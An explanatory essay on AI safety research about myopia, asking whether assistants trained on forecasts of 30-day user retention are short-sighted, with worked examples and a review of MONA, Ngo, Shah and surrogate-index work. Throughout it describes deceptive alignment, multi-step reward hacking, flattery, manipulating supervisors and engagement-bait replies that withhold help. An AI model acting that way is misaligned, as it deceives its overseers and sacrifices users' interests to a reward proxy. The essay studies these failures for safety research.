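# Are AI policies trained on predicted long-term outcomes myopic?

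## What does it mean for an AI policy to be myopic, and why would anyone want that?

A myopic AI system chooses the action with the best next result and ignores all later results. AI safety researchers took up the idea around 2019 because several of the behaviours they most fear from a capable system would benefit it only later. For example, a system might pretend to obey until nobody can correct it, which a myopic system would have no reason to do.

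Engineers can train a chat assistant to maximise a single reward for each reply, ignoring later rewards, but compute that reward from a forecast of whether the user will be active in 30 days. Researchers disagree about whether such an assistant is myopic, partly because they use the word to mean different things.

### The vocabulary, with a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define its basic terms in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and the terms apply fairly well to chat assistants. The state is the information the system uses to choose an action. For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is one whole reply. The reward is a single number that the system receives after the action. For chat assistants, it usually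 comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which replies people prefer. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and in a chat assistant the language model is the policy. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite end, such as one game of chess or one conversation, and each episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

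Rewards come one after another, so the engineer has to decide how much the later ones count. The usual answer is the discounted return, the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0 all the terms after the first vanish.

Suppose a student asks the assistant to solve a homework problem. The assistant can give the bare answer, which earns a reward of 1 now and nothing in the next two exchanges because the student leaves. Or it can explain the method, which earns 0.5 now and 0.5 in each of the next two exchanges as the student keeps working. (The numbers are invented.) The bare answer has the higher total when γ = 0, at 1 against 0.5, but the explanation does when γ = 0.9, at 1.355 against 1. The two are equal when γ is about 0.62. Each of these totals is an action value,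 usually written Q, which is the total discounted reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy from then on.

Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", so the word was already a standard, mildly unflattering technical term before anyone used it in a safety argument. They point out that maximising each immediate reward can cut off access to later ones, and that this is harmless only when actions affect nothing but the immediate reward.

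Chat models complicate this because they produce each reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually set γ = 1 across those tokens, so the algorithm treats the whole reply as one action. This training also typically has no transition from one state to the next, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the reply to one does not determine the next prompt. A model can therefore have the most far-sighted setting possible within a reply while nothing after the reply counts. From here on, a step is one reply, and myopia concerns what comes after it.

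### How the term entered AI safety

An early use of "myopic" is in the name of Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) described in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI is a theoretical design for a very general learner that would not seek power. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output, types replies and enters rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the total reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so gaining power outside would not increase its score.

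BoMAI plans over every step of an episode without discounting, but it ignores any reward after the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, in the limit it collects reward at least as well as a human mentor it consults along the way. They also conceded that this assumption makes the algorithm require far too much computation to run in practice. BoMAI's contribution is a clean argument whose key step depends on the physical room as much as on the objective.

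A few months later, Evan Hubinger described myopia more loosely in the LessWrong post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). He wanted a safety property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's workings, since nobody can test a model on every possible input, and myopia was one candidate. A myopic agent, he wrote, "only considers how best to answer the single question that you give to it" and disregards any long-term consequences. He suggested enforcing this with a stop-gradient, which blocks optimisation beyond the question.

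That October, Abram Demski, another researcher on the forum, proposed a more general definition in a post called *Defining Myopia*. He used "absolute" myopia for the case in which each output serves only the very next reward. To generalize this, he let each decision n give its own weight fₙ(i) to the i-th reward. If the weights depend only on i, all the decisions serve one common goal. If they also depend on n, as they do when decision n counts only reward n, the decisions can work against one another, and Demski proposed calling that myopic. This formula missed some cases he had in mind. He also tried describing myopia as a refusal to take certain improvements that would raise some rewards and lower none, but this covered only what a myopic agent fails to do. Five months later, replying to a reader whom the post had confused, he said he had been using the word to focus his attention on a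 cluster of cases, and thought any definition so far, including his own, was too hasty.

In a July 2020 critique of the whole approach, Richard Ngo gave a definition that an engineer can check. He defined a myopic reinforcement learner as one trained to maximise the reward received in the next timestep, with a discount rate of 0, which is again the textbook sense. He specified that this was a property of the training process. He considered whether the finished system decides without regard to long-term consequences to be a separate and badly specified question.

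Hubinger had described how a myopic agent thinks, and Ngo how engineers produce one. Neither description implies the other without further argument. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger used the term to mean myopic cognition, which myopic training might produce but does not guarantee, and they acknowledged that nobody could yet say precisely what it was. The current summary on LessWrong's *Myopia* page combines the two ideas, describing a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query and does not try to influence future outcomes. But an agent could easily optimise only for the current query and still try to influence the future, if that is how it scores well on the query.

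### The safety case

Xu and Hubinger illustrated the appeal of myopia with a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in this episode but makes it lose 10 in the next. (The example deliberately breaks the textbook rule that episodes do not affect each other.) An agent that counts both episodes equally won't press the button, but one that counts only the present episode will. Here the safety researcher wants the agent that presses, even though it looks greedy, because holding back, like deception, means giving up something now for a larger gain later.

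Hubinger and others call this kind of deception deceptive alignment. During training, a model acquires a goal its developers did not intend. If it pursued that goal openly, further training would remove the goal, so the model behaves as the developers wish until they can no longer correct it. This strategy makes sense only if the model stands to gain from cooperating now and defecting later, and Hubinger argues that a myopic agent does not. He also wrote that myopia by itself is not enough to make a model acceptable, and he wanted to combine it with a sound training goal and other checks.

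A small discount factor γ can be enough to make an agent act myopically in a particular case, but only γ = 0 works however large the future gain is. In the button case, any γ below 0.1 is enough, because pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, but that threshold depends on the size of the gain. In general, sacrificing c now for a gain of g that arrives k steps later is worthwhile whenever γᵏg is greater than c. With γ = 0.5 and a wait of ten steps, the gain must exceed 1,024 times the sacrifice. That is a strong deterrent for most purposes, but a weak one if the gain is lasting control over the agent's own reward. For every γ above zero, some gain is large enough to justify the sacrifice.

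The same reasoning applies to seeking influence. Money, computing power and the trust of people in authority are useful for almost any goal, but mostly later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) defines an agent's incentive to confront humans as the expected utility it gains by doing so at once instead of staying cooperative. For a misaligned agent, that incentive is typically zero or positive when the discount rate γ is high, meaning the agent is far-sighted. The model multiplies γ by the agent's chance of surviving each step, so an agent likely to be shut down soon behaves like a more short-sighted one. The result about far-sighted agents does not by itself show that short-sighted ones are harmless.

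A third worry is that a system will use early actions to corrupt the evaluation of later ones. A chat assistant might first persuade a user that its summaries never need checking, then write careless summaries and collect high ratings for them. Researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, because the early replies earn nothing extra unless the later ones follow. Training that rewards each reply only for itself never reinforces this groundwork. Filan (2025), on the podcast AXRP, discussed a method built on this idea with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action on a human's judgment of whether that action is generally a good one.

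Myopia can even help a system do its job. In the discussion under his post, Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to imitate a human who can consult it. A far-sighted imitator has an incentive to make the human easier to imitate in future. It could do this by returning a blank answer when consulted, since it would then have to predict only the human and not its own contribution. A myopic imitator lacks this incentive because it only tries to match the human this time.

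Myopia does not limit what a system does inside its horizon. Demski, commenting on the same post, objected that a system with a horizon of one second would consume the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the other half. Wei Dai raised a similar problem for BoMAI under Michael Cohen's forum post about it, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He imagined an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If they do, BoMAI would still have an incentive to answer no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode and the supply of reward. Cohen partly agreed, saying that BoMAI can do only tasks that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room. Those tasks include giving an answer that sounds plausible, but often not giving the true answer.

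Myopia also has a drawback, which was the centre of Ngo's critique. A one-step learner can learn to do things that are useful over the long run only if its immediate reward already includes an estimate of their long-run value. For example, an ordinary reinforcement learner can receive no reward when it sends an email and a large one when a good reply arrives, and the algorithm will credit the decision to send it. With γ = 0, the algorithm gives that decision no credit for the later reward, so a person or model has to estimate the email's value when it is sent. A predicted-outcome reward, which is a learned model's forecast of a later outcome, provides such an estimate before anyone knows the outcome.

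Training a policy on predicted long-term outcomes puts information about the future into a reward that the training algorithm treats as immediate, so whether the policy counts as myopic can depend on the definition. Under one definition, a policy is myopic if its training maximises only the next reward. A second is based on the training gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's parameters, and depends on how far into the future consequences can occur and still affect that signal. A third uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, to check whether the policy could raise its reward by influencing something later, such as the user's habits. A fourth is based on the policy's reasoning, and the policy is myopic if it ignores long-term consequences when choosing a reply, however its developers trained it. A fifth is based on the policy's decision theory, the rule that takes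 it from beliefs and goals to a choice. Depending on that rule, even a policy that values only the present reward might cooperate with copies of itself at other times.

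## What is a predicted-outcome reward, and where is one used?

A developer has to wait 30 days to find out whether a reply kept a user around for 30 days. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every reply the policy tries, and a training run involves far too many replies to wait a month on each. A predicted-outcome reward avoids the wait because it is the forecast of a learned model, called the predictor.

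### Why retention makes a poor training signal

Online platforms have the same problem when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) gathers the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, but their experiments typically last between three days and three months. The paper's main example is using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust the language model or its standing instructions.

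Retention is also a weak signal, because thirty days of conversation produce a single yes-or-no outcome and every reply may have contributed to it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe return signals at the image-sharing site Pinterest as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, faced the same problem with podcasts at Spotify and compare it to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

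Suppose that 60% of users are active after 30 days and that one style of reply would raise this to 61%. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 38,000 users in each group. Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many users, and a single reply probably has an even smaller effect.

### Building the forecast

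Developers train the predictor to estimate the outcome from what happened earlier, using conversations that are more than 30 days old, so they already know which users stayed. They then freeze the predictor (stop updating its parameters) and use it to score new replies. They wait the 30 days only once, while collecting the data.

Developers must also decide whether the predictor makes its forecast immediately, from the reply alone, or a few days later, using what the user did next as well. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for recommendations of new content in *Impatient Bandits*. Waiting for the full reward can take several weeks and slows learning, but short-term measurements reflect the real goal only imperfectly. They modeled the delayed reward using all the information available so far.

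### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long used early measurements in place of late ones, for example judging a cancer drug by tumour size before they know how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early measurements into a forecast of a long-term outcome, and when that forecast can be used in place of the outcome.

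Their method uses two sets of data. In the experimental data, researchers know who received the treatment (W = 1) and who did not (W = 0). They also know each person's background X and early outcomes S, but not yet the final outcome Y. In the observational data they know X, S and Y, but not who received the treatment. The surrogate index comes from the observational data. It is the average final outcome among people with a given background and given early outcomes:

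μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers then compute this index for everyone in the experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, its estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores:

effect on Y = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, where the early outcomes are mathematics and reading scores and the final outcome is high-school graduation. Suppose, using invented figures, that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the observational data, each extra mathematics point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The forecast effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

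The calculation is valid only under three assumptions. First, among people with the same background, treatment must be as good as randomly assigned. Second, the relation between early and final outcomes must be the same in both datasets, an assumption called comparability. The third, surrogacy, matters most here. It requires that once a researcher knows a person's early outcomes and background, learning whether that person received the treatment would not improve the forecast of the final outcome.

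Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the final outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. If smaller classes also teach children patience, and patience helps them graduate without raising their test scores, the index doesn't capture that benefit. Surrogacy can also fail if something unmeasured affects both the early and the final outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues mention free time, since people who have more of it use a platform more this week and are also more likely to stay. Visits then predict retention even if causing an extra visit wouldn't increase it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a different estimator for cases with hidden common causes.

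Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and forecast them using data from three other sites. Six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data were enough to come close to the true long-run effects, and the standard errors on employment were 35% smaller. They also prove that the method's assumptions cannot be tested with the two sets of data alone, so someone has to observe the real long-term outcome at least once.

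Early results often agree with later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But they also report that reversals are more common for changes to the quality of content, which is close to what a chat assistant changes with every reply. For a random group of users, Facebook weakened the part of its ranking that penalised low-quality posts such as clickbait. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

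Training a policy on the index is riskier than using it to evaluate a policy. An economist evaluates a treatment that somebody designed for other reasons, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, including actions that improve only the early signs. One workshop participant described a platform that finds a correlation between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days rises, but the correlation no longer holds.

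A policy trained on a surrogate index can still do well when it has few actions to choose from. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested one that chose promotional discounts for the Boston Globe. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on the newspaper's actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on the first six months' revenue did not detectably beat the existing approach. The test comparing the index-trained policy with one trained on actual 18-month revenue had little statistical power, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, so the similar results are weak evidence that the two are equally good.

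### Recommenders that use forecasts

Pinterest's system is one of the most explicit. Wang and colleagues first write down the objective they would like to maximise for each user:

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Rₜ is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. The objective is the discounted return from the previous section, with retention as the reward. A forecast from two learned models then replaces each Rₜ. One model estimates whether the user will open the recommended image, and the other estimates what the user will do afterwards, such as saving or downloading related images. The reward is the expected value of those later actions.

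To decide which later actions should count, the engineers studied people who had been using Pinterest on at most one day a week. They trained a model to predict, from one day's behaviour, which of these people would use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. About 4% did. The model's accuracy was modest, at 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted a return. Skimming many topics predicted the opposite, once the engineers allowed for how much each person had viewed. The engineers acknowledge that their evidence linking longer sessions to faster returns is observational, so it does not establish that longer sessions cause people to come back.

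Pinterest deployed a simpler system than this objective describes. Its ranking model predicts immediate and later actions for each candidate image, then adds the predictions using fixed weights. The engineers chose the weights to improve retention metrics without reducing immediate engagement. In experiments lasting three to four weeks, a reward for deeper sessions increased successful sessions (visits that include an action such as a save or a search) by 0.36% across the site and weekly active users by 0.1%.

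A penalty for images that users opened and quickly closed worked less well at first. Engineers set the threshold at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home page improved, but over a longer measurement period, retention and engagement fell among less regular users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for that group fixed the problem.

Spotify's podcast recommender directly estimates an action value, Q. For each show it might recommend, it predicts the listener's immediate response, how that response will change the listener's history with the show, and how much listening that change will add over the following weeks. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to, so using these predictions changes which shows are recommended. In one 60-day experiment, this raised the listening time attributable to recommendations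 by 81% for affected users. Ngo's email example has the same structure if a model estimates the value of sending the email.

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a paper by Google researchers, identifies patterns of behaviour that predict whether users will visit a large platform more often five months later. The researchers added those patterns to the reward of a reinforcement learning recommender and reported improvements in live experiments.

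All of these results come from companies describing their own products, and they measure how much people use those products. But they show that rewards built on forecasts can change what users do weeks later.

### Forecasts in chatbot training

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from a model that predicts which replies human annotators find more engaging. The team also trained models to predict how real users would react to a reply, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give the reply a thumbs-up. None of the five reactions listed is whether the user returns on a later day.

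The team decided these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so the model learned to favour flattery. They usually waited for the final answer instead of rating a clarifying question, so the model favoured long answers over questions. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had been before the latest reply. Meta still used two of the predictions, for continuing and for a thumbs-up, to help choose the best of several candidate replies to train on. The predictions therefore influenced the policy, but with less optimisation pressure than if they had been used directly as the reward.

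Nie and colleagues saw the danger of optimising a learned reward too hard in the twelfth version of the chatbot. The reward model trained on user conversations scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the live experiment, engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep that rate of higher-scored replies below 65%.

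Meta's training also optimises only the next reply in a fixed, partly finished conversation. The assistant in the rest of this example is trained the same way, but with the long-term targets that recommender systems use.

### Four ways to train the assistant

In each of the four set-ups below, the predictor is a model of 30-day retention. The set-ups differ in what the predictor reads, how many replies the training objective covers, and whether the developers update the predictor.

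In the reply-scored set-up, a frozen predictor f takes only the conversation so far, x, and the assistant's reply, a, as input. The assistant immediately receives the reward f(x, a). Training maximises this reward without counting later ones, so the discount factor γ is 0. This set-up is the closest to how Meta's models score a reply.

The early-signs set-up uses a different frozen predictor, g, which is applied a week after the reply. Its inputs are the user's background and their behaviour during that week, such as how often they returned. The reward is the surrogate index g(x, s), where x is the background and s is the behaviour. It is still a one-step reward, because each reply receives a single score and training ignores the scores of later replies.

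In the summed set-up, developers go back to the predictor f, but train the policy to maximise the total of its forecasts over several sessions:

f(x₁, a₁) + f(x₂, a₂) + …

Each term covers one session, and all terms count equally (γ = 1). The second session's conversation, x₂, includes the fact that the user came back and anything that happened between the sessions. Pinterest's written objective has the same form, although its deployed ranking model does not optimise it.

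The refit set-up is the same as the reply-scored one, except that developers periodically deploy the policy, wait to see which users stay, and retrain the predictor on the new data. The policy then trains against the updated predictor, and the cycle repeats. Meta has a similar cycle for its reward models. It produced 15 versions of its chatbot in about 15 months, so if it waited 30 days to see which users stayed, the results for each version would arrive at about the time the next one replaced it.

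A retention predictor that is never retrained could go out of date, as one of Meta's models of annotator preferences did. That model agreed with annotators in 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch of its training data, but in only 56% to 58% of comparisons from the next three batches.

### A worked example

Suppose a student asks the assistant for comments on an essay. The assistant can give one of four answers. The Plain answer gives full and honest comments, and the Flattering answer praises the essay more than it deserves. The Hook answer comments on half the essay and leaves the rest until tomorrow, and the Streak answer asks the student to promise to check in every day. The numbers in the table are invented.

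| Answer | User rating now | Forecast from the reply | Forecast a week later | Actual 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Hook | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Streak | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The rating is the student's score for the answer, from 0 to 1. The other columns are probabilities that the student will be active after 30 days. The predictor f makes the forecast from the reply, and the predictor g makes the later one using the student's behaviour during the week. The last column is the true share of students who would stay after that answer, which nobody knows during training.

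Both predictors overestimate Flattering by 0.06, because in the old conversations the assistant tended to praise students who were already enjoying themselves and would have stayed anyway. They are nearly right about Hook, because leaving work unfinished brings most students back.

f's forecast right after the reply is slightly lower for Streak than for Plain, but a week later Streak's forecast rises to 0.95. By then the student has kept the promise to visit every day, and in the old data nearly everyone who visited daily stayed. Those earlier students came because they wanted to, but many of the students who promised get tired of it and leave, so only 55% stay. Surrogacy fails here because a week of daily visits is a weaker sign that a student will stay when the assistant has asked for the visits.

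For the summed set-up, suppose the student's second session is a week after the first. For simplicity, the forecast in the second session equals the week-later forecast in the table, whatever the assistant says there, so only the first answer can change the total.

To compare training on ratings with training on forecasts, suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning typically makes an answer more likely when its reward is above the average for the policy's answers, and less likely when it is below. With ratings as the reward, the average is 0.75. Flattering is rated 0.85 and Plain 0.80, while Hook and Streak are below average, so training makes Flattering and Plain more common at first. This raises the average, and once it passes 0.80, Plain is below average too. If training continues long enough, the policy ends up almost always giving the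 Flattering answer.

When the same policy is trained in the reply-scored set-up, its average forecast starts at 0.64. Hook's forecast is 0.72 and Flattering's is 0.66, while Plain and Streak are below the average and become less likely. Once the average passes 0.66, Flattering becomes less likely too, and the policy settles on Hook. Hook receives its reward before the student has come back, and would receive the same reward if the student never came back.

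## Does a one-step objective make the policy myopic?

The definition of myopia that is easiest to check depends only on what the training maximises. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write it as an equation. (MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the method that David Lindner discussed on AXRP.) In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy should choose, in each state s, the action a that maximises

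r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and v(s′) is the total reward, possibly discounted, expected from s′ onward under the policy. E is the average over possible next states. Myopic optimisation maximises r(s, a) alone, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as equivalent to setting γ = 0.

Three of the four ways of training the chat assistant meet this definition. In the reply-scored set-up, the forecast f(x, a) is the only reward that counts when the policy chooses a reply. The refit set-up has the same objective because the predictor stays fixed between updates. The early-signs set-up also meets the definition, even though its reward arrives a week after the reply, because the discount rate applies to steps, not days. The summed set-up does not, because it adds up the forecasts from several sessions with γ = 1.

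An engineer can settle the question by reading the training code, without knowing anything about how the trained model reasons. But the equation puts no limit on what r may contain, and MONA depends on that freedom. Its reward has two parts:

r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is the reward an action gets immediately. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In Ngo's email example, sending the email gets an rᴵ of 0, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of what a good answer would be worth. A retention forecast is entirely approval, because the assistant gets no immediate reward and f(x, a) estimates what will happen in a month.

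### How a one-step learner reaches the long-run optimum

Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training can produce the best long-run policy if the reward contains the right forecast. They start with a task that has only the instantaneous reward rᴵ and take a policy π* that earns the highest possible total in it. Let v*(s) be the total that π* can expect from state s onward. They then set the approval for each action to the average of v* over the states that might follow, which makes the MONA reward

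rᴵ(s, a) + E[v*(s′)]

This is the action value Q*(s, a) under π*. A one-step learner picks the action with the highest Q* in every state. By the Bellman optimality criterion, a standard result in reinforcement learning, such a policy is optimal for the whole task.

In the homework example from the first section, a learner with γ = 0 and no approval gives the bare answer. With γ = 0.9, the discounted later rewards from explaining add up to 0.855. If the overseer adds that amount to the reward for explaining, the γ = 0 learner compares 1 for the bare answer with 1.355 for explaining, so it explains. It is still trained only on immediate reward, but it behaves like a learner with γ = 0.9.

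This is an existence proof, as Farquhar and colleagues say. Anyone who could compute v* exactly would already have solved the task. They also prove a weaker result that fits the chat assistant better. If the approval comes from the value of an ordinary expert policy, which need not be optimal, one-step maximisation picks the best next action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The resulting policy does at least as well as the expert from every state.

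A retention predictor resembles this second case. Developers train it on conversations with an earlier version of the assistant, so f(x, a) estimates how likely a student is to stay if the assistant gives reply a and the earlier version handles the rest of the month. If these estimates are accurate, one-step training produces an assistant that retains at least as many students as the earlier version.

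In the refit set-up, developers repeat this improvement, a procedure known as policy iteration. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current policy's actions and switching to the actions that look best. With exact estimates and finitely many states and actions, it reaches the long-run optimum. In the refit cycle, retraining the predictor corresponds to the first stage and retraining the policy to the second.

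Suppose that in one round the assistant learns to greet returning students with the rest of their essay comments. Students who received the Hook answer now have a better reason to return, so the updated predictor scores Hook higher in the next round. Each round rewards a reply only for its own forecast, but together the two rounds produce a two-step plan. This is an inference from the textbook result, and a real cycle would be much noisier. The deployed assistant also gives some replies so rarely that the predictor learns little about them.

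In the essay example, the reply-scored policy chooses Hook. A second policy, trained on the real outcome with no discounting, gets a reward of 1 if the student is active on day 30 and 0 otherwise. It also chooses Hook, which has the highest actual retention at 0.70. The predictor's errors do not change the result here, because its error on Flattering would have to more than double before Flattering overtook Hook.

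Under the one-step definition, the reply-scored policy is myopic and the second policy is not, though they give the student the same answer. Two policies can also both count as myopic and behave very differently. One trained on the student's immediate rating chooses Flattering, and one trained on early signs chooses Streak. The definition describes a training procedure, but a policy's behaviour depends on what goes into the reward.

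A longer horizon also doesn't reliably produce better long-run results. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which only the first of three decisions matters. A learner that optimises one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, the most possible. A learner that optimises two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce these totals. With those rewards, the two-step learner would avoid the upper path because it would count the −10 but not the 100.

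They use this example to explain why they cannot prove that myopic optimisation rules out multi-step reward hacking. A one-step learner can still set up a later hack if the groundwork happens to score well by itself, though they consider it highly unlikely that a myopic agent would find and exploit a long hack this way. That seems right when rewards are purely immediate. But when the reward is a retention forecast, groundwork that brings users back raises the reward directly, so a learner could find it without relying on chance.

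### The same training with the reward moved

If γ = 0 allows any long-run behaviour that a forecast can express, the discount rate may reflect little more than where the engineer entered the reward. Ngo made this argument in 2020, more than four years before MONA. He compared a standard learner trained on some reward with a one-step learner trained on the action values derived from that reward, and pointed out that the same behaviour scores well in both. The MONA theorem states essentially the same fact. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect that myopic training can be useful, while Ngo took it as a reason to doubt that myopic training makes a system safer.

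Ngo also showed how to convert in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any score that a one-step learner maximises. A far-sighted learner will make the same choices if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner receives the score for its action and then loses the best score it could get next. When it adds up its rewards, each amount it lost cancels the score it collects a step later, and only the first score remains.

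We can see the cancellation in the essay example with two sessions, γ = 1, and M as the reply-scored forecast. The learner loses nothing in the second session because it is the last.

| First answer | Reward in session 1 | Reward in session 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.66 − 0.66 = 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Hook | 0.72 − 0.72 = 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
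| Streak | 0.58 − 0.95 = −0.37 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The totals equal the original one-step forecasts, so this learner also chooses Hook. Its engineers could accurately say they trained it with no discounting across two sessions.

The conversion assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training. If an agent could inflate its reward in certain later steps, a far-sighted learner would have reason to steer towards those steps, and Ngo accepted that a one-step learner would not seek them out in the same way. The formula also needs the best score among all possible next actions, which nobody can compute exactly when the actions are whole written replies. A far-sighted learner also has to work out which earlier action led to each later reward, and Ngo agreed that the one-step version will learn better if an engineer merely moves the reward in this way.

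Another commenter objected that the formula works for any scoring rule, even one that assigns every action a random number, so the existence of an equivalent far-sighted reward cannot show that the training is dangerous. That seems correct. Ngo's argument establishes that γ = 0 does not restrict which policy is optimal. It leaves open whether one-step training reacts differently to mistakes in the reward, which is what the people defending one-step training cared about.

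The same problem arises when a person makes the forecast. *Non-myopia stories*, a later forum post that credits the point to Ngo, describes an AI that adds one feature to a company's software in each training episode. A programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it would bring in. The post calls this objective implicitly non-myopic because the AI gets its score within the episode, but the score concerns the company's growth after the episode ends.

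### What Ngo and Shah disagreed about

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was later senior author on the MONA paper, replied to Ngo's critique and agreed that one-step training need not produce a system that ignores the future when it reasons. He still defended one-step training because he thought its errors were milder. He argued that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, whereas a small mistake in a person's approval of individual actions probably won't.

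Ngo had objected that one-step training forces the supervisor to judge an action before anyone knows what it led to. Shah answered that the supervisor could watch the whole sequence of events first and then score each action separately. Ngo replied that they were using "myopia" in two senses. Training can be called myopic because the evaluation of an action does not depend on the action's effects, or because the agent does no credit assignment, meaning that it never has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. Shah's proposal is myopic only in the second sense.

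Ngo thought that if myopia is meant to stop an agent from steering its supervisor into a mistaken judgment, only the idea about effects will work. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that together persuade the supervisor that the final result is wonderful. A supervisor who waits until the end will approve of all ten, and training will reinforce them all. One large reward at the end would reinforce the same actions in an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it makes no difference that the supervisor, rather than the agent, assigned credit to the earlier actions.

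Shah accepted this for manipulation and said that in that case the supervisor should evaluate before the ten actions are over. But he thought rewards often fail in other ways. He mentioned a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same ones repeatedly. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

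Ngo doubted that early evaluation would help either. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans for the book to contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and an accurate prediction would include the propaganda, which might persuade the supervisor. If the supervisor's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, he argued, they are also too vague to train an agent on anything difficult. For instance, training an agent to build a rocket requires knowing months ahead which bolts the rocket will need.

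Shah and Ngo ended up agreeing on where they differed. Shah thought a person can approve or disapprove of an action without estimating its consequences. He pointed out that most people reject killing one patient to save five with the organs, usually without adding up outcomes. Ngo thought that for any task worth training a powerful agent on, approval would amount to a prediction of consequences. In his example, a supervisor approves of actions according to how many berries they will lead the agent to collect, so the agent learns to seek power whenever power leads to berries. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove.

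A retention forecast is like Ngo's berry example, with active users instead of berries. Shah's answer depended on a supervisor who can object to the action itself, but the predictor f outputs only the probability that the student will be active in 30 days. Withholding half the comments on an essay lowers that probability only if similar behaviour drove students away in the old conversations, and in the example it kept them active. Even if errors in human approval are mild, that gives little support to a reward that is only a forecast.

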